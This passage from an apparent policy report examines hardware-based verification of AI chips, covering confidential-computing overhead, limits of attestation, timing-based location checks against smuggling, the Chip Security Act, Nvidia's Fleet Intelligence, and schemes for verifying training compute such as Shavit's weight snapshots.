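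The second half of that statement still depends partly on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues disclose that some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering work to replace with open components. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it against the agreed list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not independently reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system. In general, an enclave's privacy depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. Here the cloud provider also owned the model, so it had an interest in the contents of the test. Two companies with a working relationship can accept this arrangement, but it probably would not be acceptable to rival states.

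Neither pilot showed that the model in the enclave was the one the developer offered to its users. A rule on safety tests would require proof of this.

### What confidential computing costs

Attestation alone has very little effect on performance. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as typically a single event at start-up, which adds no delay to later requests. The slowdown in confidential mode comes from continuous encryption, and estimates of its size vary widely.

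In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200s. Yin and Wang (2026) made similar comparisons on the newer B300 in *The Serialized Bridge*. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but their paper reports unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

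| Workload | Hardware | Loss of speed in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic inside the GPU | B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving a model, well-configured software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a model, Nvidia's benchmark | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
| Serving a model, before software fixes | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
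| Serving a model, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training in a 16-bit format | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The average loss of throughput in Nvidia's benchmark was nearly 4 per cent. Only two of the fourteen configurations lost 2 per cent or less, which is the loss implied by Nvidia's headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance.

The results differ so much because protection slows the GPU's communication with the rest of the machine but hardly affects its arithmetic. Each time the server hands the GPU a piece of work, it has to encrypt the command. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per hand-over from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, each step of generating text took about 185 hand-overs. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so output fell by a third. Better software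 avoids most of the loss by bundling many pieces of work into one hand-over, or by copying results back while the GPU keeps working.

Software can do less about traffic between GPUs. Encryption slowed those links by 10 to 18 per cent in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Training slows most because the chips must keep exchanging results, and in an 8-bit format each training step took 24 per cent longer. The tests used only a single server. In confidential mode, a network card can no longer write directly into a GPU's memory, so data for another server has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay. A frontier training run spans many servers, so on this hardware it would probably lose more than 13 per cent.

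A daily attestation clearly slows a chip by less than users will tolerate, as premise 2 requires, and so does confidential computing when it is used to serve a model on well-configured software. The slowdown for large training runs is still unknown.

### Support across many chips

Gu and colleagues could protect only one of the eight H100s in their test server at a time, because the machine did not support a multi-GPU configuration. Products available in 2026 can protect multiple GPUs within a single server, though some of the literature still describes the one-GPU limit as general. Nvidia's table of supported platforms lists multi-GPU modes for the H100, H200 and B200. On the older Hopper chips, one customer receives the whole group of linked GPUs, and the system treats the links between them as private. Blackwell servers instead encrypt the links, across up to eight GPUs.

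Yin and Wang also divided a B300 server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs and ran separate customers' workloads side by side. But they found that the server's operator still controls the software that manages the switches between GPUs, and that a customer's attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up.

Protection for a whole rack is only now becoming available. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced it in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and that partners' systems are due in the second half of the year. A compatibility list dated 21 October from Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, still classed the NVL72 as "expected". The parts of such a rack can at least be attested individually, and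 Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to the company's newest GPU switches and several of its network cards. According to Nertney and Gilson, the harder task is to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

Super Protocol's list also mentions an option for existing Blackwell racks, Confidential Bare Metal, which Nvidia announced on the same day. The customer builds and secures all the software on the machine, including the host operating system. In Nvidia's documentation on customer-controlled hosts, the customer's software and administrators are trusted, but the data centre's owner is not. This suits an AI company that wants to hide its model from the data centre's owner, but is much less suitable for a verifier, because the AI company is likely to be the prover and its administrators' claims are the ones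 that need checking.

A leading training run would need many such racks. Trask and colleagues treat confidential clusters of many servers as a milestone not yet reached.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a particular genuine chip responded to a particular request while running firmware with known hashes. This assumes that nobody has stolen the keys or broken the protections around them, and researchers have found flaws in the Intel and AMD features on which confidential GPUs depend. Nvidia's documentation defines attestation more broadly, as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Attestation confirms that a system is "operating as intended" only in the sense that it is running the intended firmware.

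By itself, the attestation gives no information about the workload. If two B200s run the same firmware in the same configuration, both return the same *m*, even if one is training a forbidden model and the other is forecasting the weather. Confidential computing also measures the application, but only if the prover chooses to run it in an enclave. Even then, the application may be a general tool for running AI models. In Google's pilot, the weights entered the enclave separately, so a hash of the software stack would not have identified the model.

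The attestation also does not identify the user. The certificate belongs to the chip, so a rented GPU's attestation does not show whether the customer is a hospital or an army.

Attestation also gives no information about chips that nobody reports. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 GPUs to a country and 9,200 of them attest every day. The other 800 may be broken, in storage or running in a hidden data centre. The verifier can detect the shortfall only by comparing the number of chips that attest with sales records, and it would then have to find the missing chips by other means.

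A hash of the firmware can't reveal changes to the circuits underneath it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem. A state that suspects a back door in foreign chips would want that comparison before relying on anything the chips sign.

Attestation could support claims about workloads if the attested firmware kept a record of those workloads. The verifier would then know which program had produced the record, but would still have to judge whether the record was detailed enough to show a violation.

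## Checking where a chip is

A verifier can check a chip's location by timing the attestation exchange, without needing a record of the chip's work. The chip cannot sign the verifier's random number until the number arrives, and no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply with a valid signature shows that the chip is close to the server that sent the number. Location is the clearest test of the argument for built-in verification. Recent Nvidia GPUs already hold the signing keys, most of the remaining work is software, and the check directly measures what the rule restricts, which is the presence of certain chips in certain countries.

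Smuggling is the main reason for interest in these checks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has too few resources to trace many of these shipments.

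### From reply time to distance

The check needs a trusted server at a known location, which the literature calls a landmark. The server starts a clock when it sends the random number. If the signed reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered the distance *d* between them twice, so at a speed of *v* kilometres per millisecond:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100*t* km of the server. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond, which raises the limit to 150*t* km. The chip may be much nearer than the limit, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

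Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a server there receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip is at most 600 km away if the signal went through fibre, and at most 900 km away even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre and 13 in a vacuum. But it could still be outside Singapore, for example in Kuala Lumpur, which is only about 300 km away.

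Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the best-known design in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They used real network delays to calculate how far a machine could be from a server in Osaka. A machine in Tokyo replied in 9.33 milliseconds, which put it within 933 km and ruled out China. A machine in Shanghai took 48.48 milliseconds, which put it within 4,848 km, so it could have been in China and an investigator would have had reason to look further.

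The Tokyo result depends on assuming that the signal went through fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit grows to about 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai, about 1,360 km away, falls within that limit, so a legal chip in Tokyo would fail the stricter test. Based on some experimenting with real delays, Brass and Aarne expected such false alarms to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem in this case, because the reply would come back sooner.

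The closer a permitted city is to a forbidden one, the less time the verifier can allow:

| Server | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Reply needed, fibre limit | Reply needed, vacuum limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | Under 20 ms | Under 13.3 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | Under 13.6 ms | Under 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | Under 6 ms | Under 4 ms |
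| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | Under 1 ms | Under 0.7 ms |

The case in the last row is almost unworkable over the ordinary internet. A chip in Gdansk would have to be very close to the server to reply in time. If the verifier allowed more time, a chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad could pass too, especially if its owner leased a direct fibre line to avoid the usual detours. Brass and Aarne estimate that such a line rents for between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a state or a large company could easily afford.

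A leased line can bring a reply close to the fibre limit but cannot beat it. A radio or laser link might beat it, because its signals travel through air or space at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne think this would take a great deal of effort and might not work, since converting the signal between fibre and radio at each end takes time. A verifier worried about such links can base the limit on the vacuum speed instead, and pay for more servers to keep false alarms down.

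### Why a slow reply proves little

Reply times can show that a chip is near a server but cannot show that it is far from one, because the chip's owner can always slow its replies. A chip in Shanghai could wait a third of a second before answering a server across the street. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 milliseconds is consistent with any location, even at the fibre speed.

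Signal delays can be just as uninformative when no one is trying to deceive. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

The verifier should check that a chip is near a server in a permitted country by requiring it to reply within a fixed time. An owner who adds delay then only makes the chip fail. Slow replies to a server in China would not show that a chip was outside China, because the owner could have added the delay. Schemes that estimate a chip's position from its delays to several servers are easier to fool, because the owner can slow some replies more than others. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping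 detection.

A missed deadline is only a reason to investigate. The network may have been congested, the data centre may have no internet connection, or the chip may have been smuggled to a city such as Shenzhen. A chip that never replies is even harder to interpret. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. The verifier would learn of a diverted shipment mainly by noticing that a batch of chips sold to, say, a Malaysian distributor had not responded to a server some weeks after delivery.

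Brass and Aarne recommend a central registry of chips, their buyers and their intended locations, so that the verifier can notice such gaps. A smuggler would then need chips registered close enough to their real location for the reply times to be believable. This is possible around Kaliningrad but very hard between, for example, Canada and South Africa. If a shell company had already closed, investigators could still use the registry to find out which distributor to ask about.

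### The key behind the signature

Timing locates the device that computed the signature. The verifier can treat that device's location as the chip's only if no other device has the chip's key.

The timed check works well against relaying, which is a problem for ordinary attestation. If a machine in Singapore forwarded the number to a chip in Hainan, the round trip between them would add at least 13 milliseconds, so the reply would miss a 6-millisecond deadline.

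The location check cannot detect a copied key. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the chip to China. The computer would then pass every check on the chip's behalf. Brass and Aarne list the secrecy of the key among their assumptions, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract it. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A working system would have to tell apart many thousands of chips of the same model and prevent smugglers from imitating a chip's fingerprint with another machine.

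This weakness may be tolerable for export control. Every H100 has a different key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys and would probably damage some of the chips. But a state that wanted to hide a smaller number of chips from a treaty partner would have more time, better laboratories and less concern about the cost.

The obvious alternatives to timing are much weaker. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but its signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built equipment to forge them for about $200. Internet addresses and nearby Wi-Fi networks are also easy to fake, and one demonstration cost less than $120. These methods all rely on signals or records that the chip's owner can manipulate. Timing is far less precise than GPS, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method and the number of servers, but the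 owner cannot make signals travel faster than light.

### Servers, software and money

In Brass and Aarne's design, each chip needs a unique secret key, a way to sign a short message, and a small program that talks to the servers. The chip does not need an accurate clock, because the server does the timing. The servers can be ordinary ones, preferably installed in data centres with fast connections and locked down so that they run nothing else.

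Several servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, because they are so far from China and Russia. East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia need more, about one for each major city or subregion. Brass and Aarne estimate that the system would need several dozen servers at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

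Their own figures for each server, which they call extremely tentative, are $1,500 to $3,000 for installation and $2,000 to $6,500 a year afterwards. At those rates, four dozen servers would cost between $360,000 and $1.08 million over three years, so the headline estimate is plausible but leaves little for other expenses. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Having more servers would put them near the world's major data centres, which should also reduce false alarms. Even the highest of these sums is small compared with the trade it is meant to disrupt. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

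The chips themselves seem to need only new software. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months.

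Researchers have also demonstrated the method on H100s, using Google's ordinary cloud service for the landmark servers. That suggests a verifier could rent much of the network it needs. Nvidia built its own version and demonstrated it privately in late 2025. An Nvidia official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that uses confidential computing features and estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The company expected to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

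These demonstrations are good evidence that an AI chip can run verification functions (premise 2), at least for this very simple function, which doesn't use the general-purpose arithmetic units. They provide much less evidence about premise 3, because nobody in them was trying to cheat.

### The CSET assessment

The most thorough policy study so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare the available methods by how far a regulator can verify the result, how accurate and secure the method is, and how easily the regulator can repeat it. They conclude that the best system would combine timed checks with physical inspections, because timed checks are cheaper and scale better to large numbers of chips, while an inspector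 can find out why a particular chip has failed to answer.

CSET ranks timed checks above other ways of locating a chip, and above inventory software, video inspections, and schemes in which owners send chips back for examination. Video inspections could be faked, since AI can now generate a convincing tour of a data centre.

The study is less optimistic about location checks than Brass and Aarne were. It predicts that the checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also argues that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. This is a fair correction to some of the advocacy, which can give the impression that a few dozen cheap servers are the whole system. The servers are probably the cheapest part. Someone also has to keep the registry up to date as chips change hands, deal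 with false alarms, and send people to investigate in places such as Malaysia.

CSET recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that ran its own servers would be looking for evidence against its own customers.

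CSET advises regulators to start by letting companies choose and test their own methods, rather than mandating one technology. BIS could then require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill originally required the first mechanisms within 180 days of becoming law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks, while trade associations asked Congress for a full review of the checks' technical feasibility before it legislated.

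The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Besides location checks, it would require chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

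Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, has since given a different account of Nvidia's position. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story. But Foster's account fits Nvidia's earlier demonstration of a location feature based on delay, and it is difficult to see how the same feature could be infeasible if Congress required it. A better objection is that no one has tested such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have a reason to evade it.

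The bill does not require timed checks. The version the committee passed defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include physical measures as well as software, firmware and hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Newsroom America also lists companies' own statements among the options. The Commerce Department would choose, and would have a year from enactment to impose a requirement using techniques that were feasible on the date of enactment. The department could therefore comply with visits and stock lists alone, without requiring chips to sign anything.

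A practical reason for this latitude is that some data centres are kept off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents on-site audits as a way to accommodate them. But Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, and that an owner who knows the date can change what the auditors will find. For instance, an owner could borrow a few racks of GPUs for the day.

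By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Negotiators had made few changes to the three measures. The final text was due within days, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If that wording survives, the Commerce Department could choose inventory software, one of the methods that CSET found less robust than timed checks.

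### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia acted before Congress did. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would expand its export compliance programmes, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate about chips that had reached China. Nvidia will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

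This gives a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips a commercial reason to install the agent and keep it running, even though Nvidia had described the product as opt-in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said the reseller would gladly promise to use the tool if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

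How much the tool can prove about location is less clear. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The version demonstrated in 2025 measured delay, but the technical description Nvidia published with the product's release in May 2026 does not mention delay measurement. It describes signed reports on a chip's identity and firmware, and says that customers can view their machines in groups enrolled under the same physical or cloud location. If the audits use such a label, they depend on the customer's word about where the machines are. A signature from the chip would confirm that the GPU is genuine, but not whether it is in Jakarta or Shanghai. Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, so it cannot confirm even that they are genuine.

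The other limit is coverage. Nvidia says that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China alone is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. The requirement should bring many more machines under monitoring, but they will belong to companies that intend to stay in business and buy again. A shell company could accept the condition, take delivery and never install the agent. Nvidia would see that none of the customer's GPUs were reporting, but this would help only if someone followed it up before the company vanished.

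### The user at the other end

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them from Beijing. The GPUs would pass the check by answering a nearby server in a few milliseconds, and no chips would have been smuggled. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an early criticism of the bill, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving a US firm's regional customers or might be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU's reply time would be the same in both cases.

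The article goes too far in concluding that tracking chips yields little of use to national security. Physical smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI describes is a large problem in its own right, and a check that made it harder would be worth having. But some buyers would respond by renting access to chips that stay where they are. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Nvidia Affair* argues that access to a chip's computing power is now a strategic asset as well as the chip itself, and that controlling this access requires checks on cloud customers.

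US policy has started to move in that direction. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence bill, contains provisions against remote use by Chinese AI companies. To enforce such rules, investigators need to know who the cloud provider's customers are, and this requires contracts, payments and identity checks, which a chip cannot access.

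Under a treaty between rival states, the verifier would already know that the prover had chips on its own territory, and would instead use location checks to confirm that they stayed in the declared data centres. Knowing which country a chip was in would not be precise enough. A server inside the data centre could place a chip within 10 to 15 km if it received a reply in 0.1 milliseconds, provided that the chip could sign that quickly. But the prover would have physical access to the server, and could try to take control of it and falsify the times. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift a machine's apparent location by about 700 km. They name servers in China as a particular risk because Chinese agents could get physical access to them.

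Successful checks would help the parties account for declared chips and notice if any went missing. Like attestation, they would reveal nothing about the workload, so they would not help verify a limit on training.

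## Checking what a chip has computed

To verify compliance with a limit on AI training, the verifier needs a record of the chips' work, which neither attestation nor a location check provides. The record has to show how much the chips computed, what they computed, and whether the owner left anything out. Each of these has to be checked separately, because an operation count can be accurate even if the owner lies about the purpose of the run, and a true description of one run does not rule out other, undisclosed runs.

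### Counting operations

Engineers estimate the size of a training run from the model's parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. In the forward pass, each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. That makes about six operations per parameter for each token:

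training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit formats. If 10,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that rate, they finish in 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. The job takes 25 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

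Such a run is 36 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and well above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Regulators learn these figures from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

A chip could count the operations itself. The H100's performance counters already do this for debugging, and protected firmware could in principle sign the totals. However, developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. A counter includes these repeated operations but the formula above does not, so a treaty would have to specify which number it limits. Each counter also covers only one chip. In the example, each of the 10,000 chips would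 count 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any proposed limit, so the verifier would have to know that they had all worked on the same model.

Designers have proposed dedicated meters that would be harder to tamper with than the counters. In one design, small security blocks across the chip hold an allowance that falls with each authorised computation. Another places a guarantee processor beside the chip, where it can also avoid counting the same work twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development. It cites a CNAS estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

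Chip-hours are a cruder measure, but counting them requires no new hardware, and cloud companies already bill by them. An H100 can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations in an hour, so a job that used fewer than about 278,000 chip-hours cannot have reached 10^24 FLOP in that format, however efficient its code. At a more typical 40 per cent of peak, reaching that limit would take about 694,000 chip-hours. The verifier can clear any job below about 278,000 chip-hours but needs more information about larger ones.

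The lower figure depends on the number format. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the older A100's peak rate doubles when the work uses 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit formats. If the H100's rate doubles in the same way, the verifier can clear only jobs below 139,000 chip-hours unless it knows which format the owner used. Actual rates also range from below 1 per cent of peak to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the code, according to Baker and colleagues.

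### Signed certificates for workloads

Counting operations or chip-hours doesn't show whether a chip was training a language model or forecasting the weather. To show what a chip computed, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which the chip signs a statement of how it produced a result. A certificate might state that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced a given answer.

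In one outline, the owner labels each job as training or inference when loading it, and declares where in memory the model and data will be. Attested system software then checks the labels against the code and the movement of data while the job runs. During training, for example, data moves between chips as they repeatedly combine their results to update the model. If the labels are accurate, the software signs the certificate or a log that the verifier can test later. Confidential computing could keep the model and data secret during those tests.

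The software has to observe the calculation from inside, not just examine what leaves the cluster, because an owner could encode a forbidden model in harmless-looking output. Developers have released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software. The full version would need system software that can identify what disguised code is doing, which is still an open problem.

### Shavit's snapshots and replay

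A scheme from 2023 demands less judgement from the chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chip save occasional evidence of its work, which inspectors would interpret afterwards. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a piece of the model's weights. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies that piece to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the piece and saves the hash where only the firmware can write. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

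The owner must also keep a transcript of every training run, consisting of its settings, its data in the order used, and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model). An inspector later selects a chip, reads the saved hash, and asks the owner for the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same piece by chance.

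The verifier then has to find out whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Shavit borrows from proof-of-learning, a method that other researchers devised in 2021 for proving who had trained a model. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. Starting from the earlier one, *W*ᵢ, it repeats the next *k* training steps with the declared data and compares its result, *W′*ᵢ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint that the owner saved:

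‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W′*ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small random differences between machines. The check would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to protect the owner's secrets.

If a transcript has 1,000 segments, replaying ten of them takes about 1 per cent of the compute used in the original run. Ten random segments are enough to expose a transcript that is false throughout. But if an owner spliced together parts of two real runs, only one segment in 1,000 might fail to reproduce, and ten checks would find it only 1 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that the verifier also run low-compute tests on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

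Shavit's verifier also faces a better-equipped cheat than proof-of-learning was designed to catch. The original method assumed that the cheat had obtained a finished model and wanted to fake its training history. In Shavit's setting, the cheat is the owner, who carried out the real training run, knows its full history, and might use as much computing power again to produce a false version. Researchers have already found ways to fool the original method, and Shavit leaves a provably secure replacement as an open problem.

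Some defences make forgery harder. The treaty could require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, which would stop an owner from reporting one long run as several short ones. It could also require the owner to log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. Because the owner does not yet know what weights the chip will save, they cannot construct a false history that leads to them. Verifiers can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly learned from most recently. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers had done only limited testing of these defences by mid-2025. Developers also now make heavy use of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, and that data cannot be logged in advance.

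### How many chips to inspect

The verifier can inspect a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of an owner's chips hold evidence of a violation, inspecting 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding some, because the chance that all 300 lack it is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Such evidence would include a saved piece of a forbidden model and signs that someone had tampered with the logging.

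In general, to find evidence with probability *p* when a share *q* of the chips hold it, the verifier needs *s* inspections:

*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

The total number of chips affects this formula through *q*, because a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for 10^24 FLOP of training over 30 days. This takes at least 386 chips, or 0.39 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips will have saved at least one during the training, so *q* is about 0.37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the verifier would have to inspect 627 chips a month, or about 7,600 a year.

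Shavit made the same calculation for other sizes of run:

| Training run | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These numbers apply to a run that reaches at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before the run passed the limit cannot prove that the run exceeded it, because the owner could have stopped at that point.

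The right-hand column is closer to monitoring the whole world. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so 10 million H100s and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 760 inspectors. That is feasible (the IAEA had 280 in 2021), but the number of inspections grows with the stock of chips, and a lower limit would require even more. The verifier also has to draw the sample from a complete list of chips, because inspections cannot find a run on chips missing from the list.

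The scheme has another gap because the chips can run many kinds of programs. Shavit calls them "general-purpose hardware accelerators" and saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network, in which case it should save weights, or running a climate model. Until someone found a way, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored.

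### Telling training from other work

Workload classifiers, programs that infer the type of job from measurements such as power use and memory traffic, might close that gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as enforcers of AI rules, reports 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, using records from a university computing cluster (the MIT Supercloud Dataset). The paper warns that such results may not carry over to the largest AI workloads in commercial data centres. The people who ran the jobs also had no reason to disguise them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against users who did.

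Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings contain no code or data, and collecting them does not slow the chip. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

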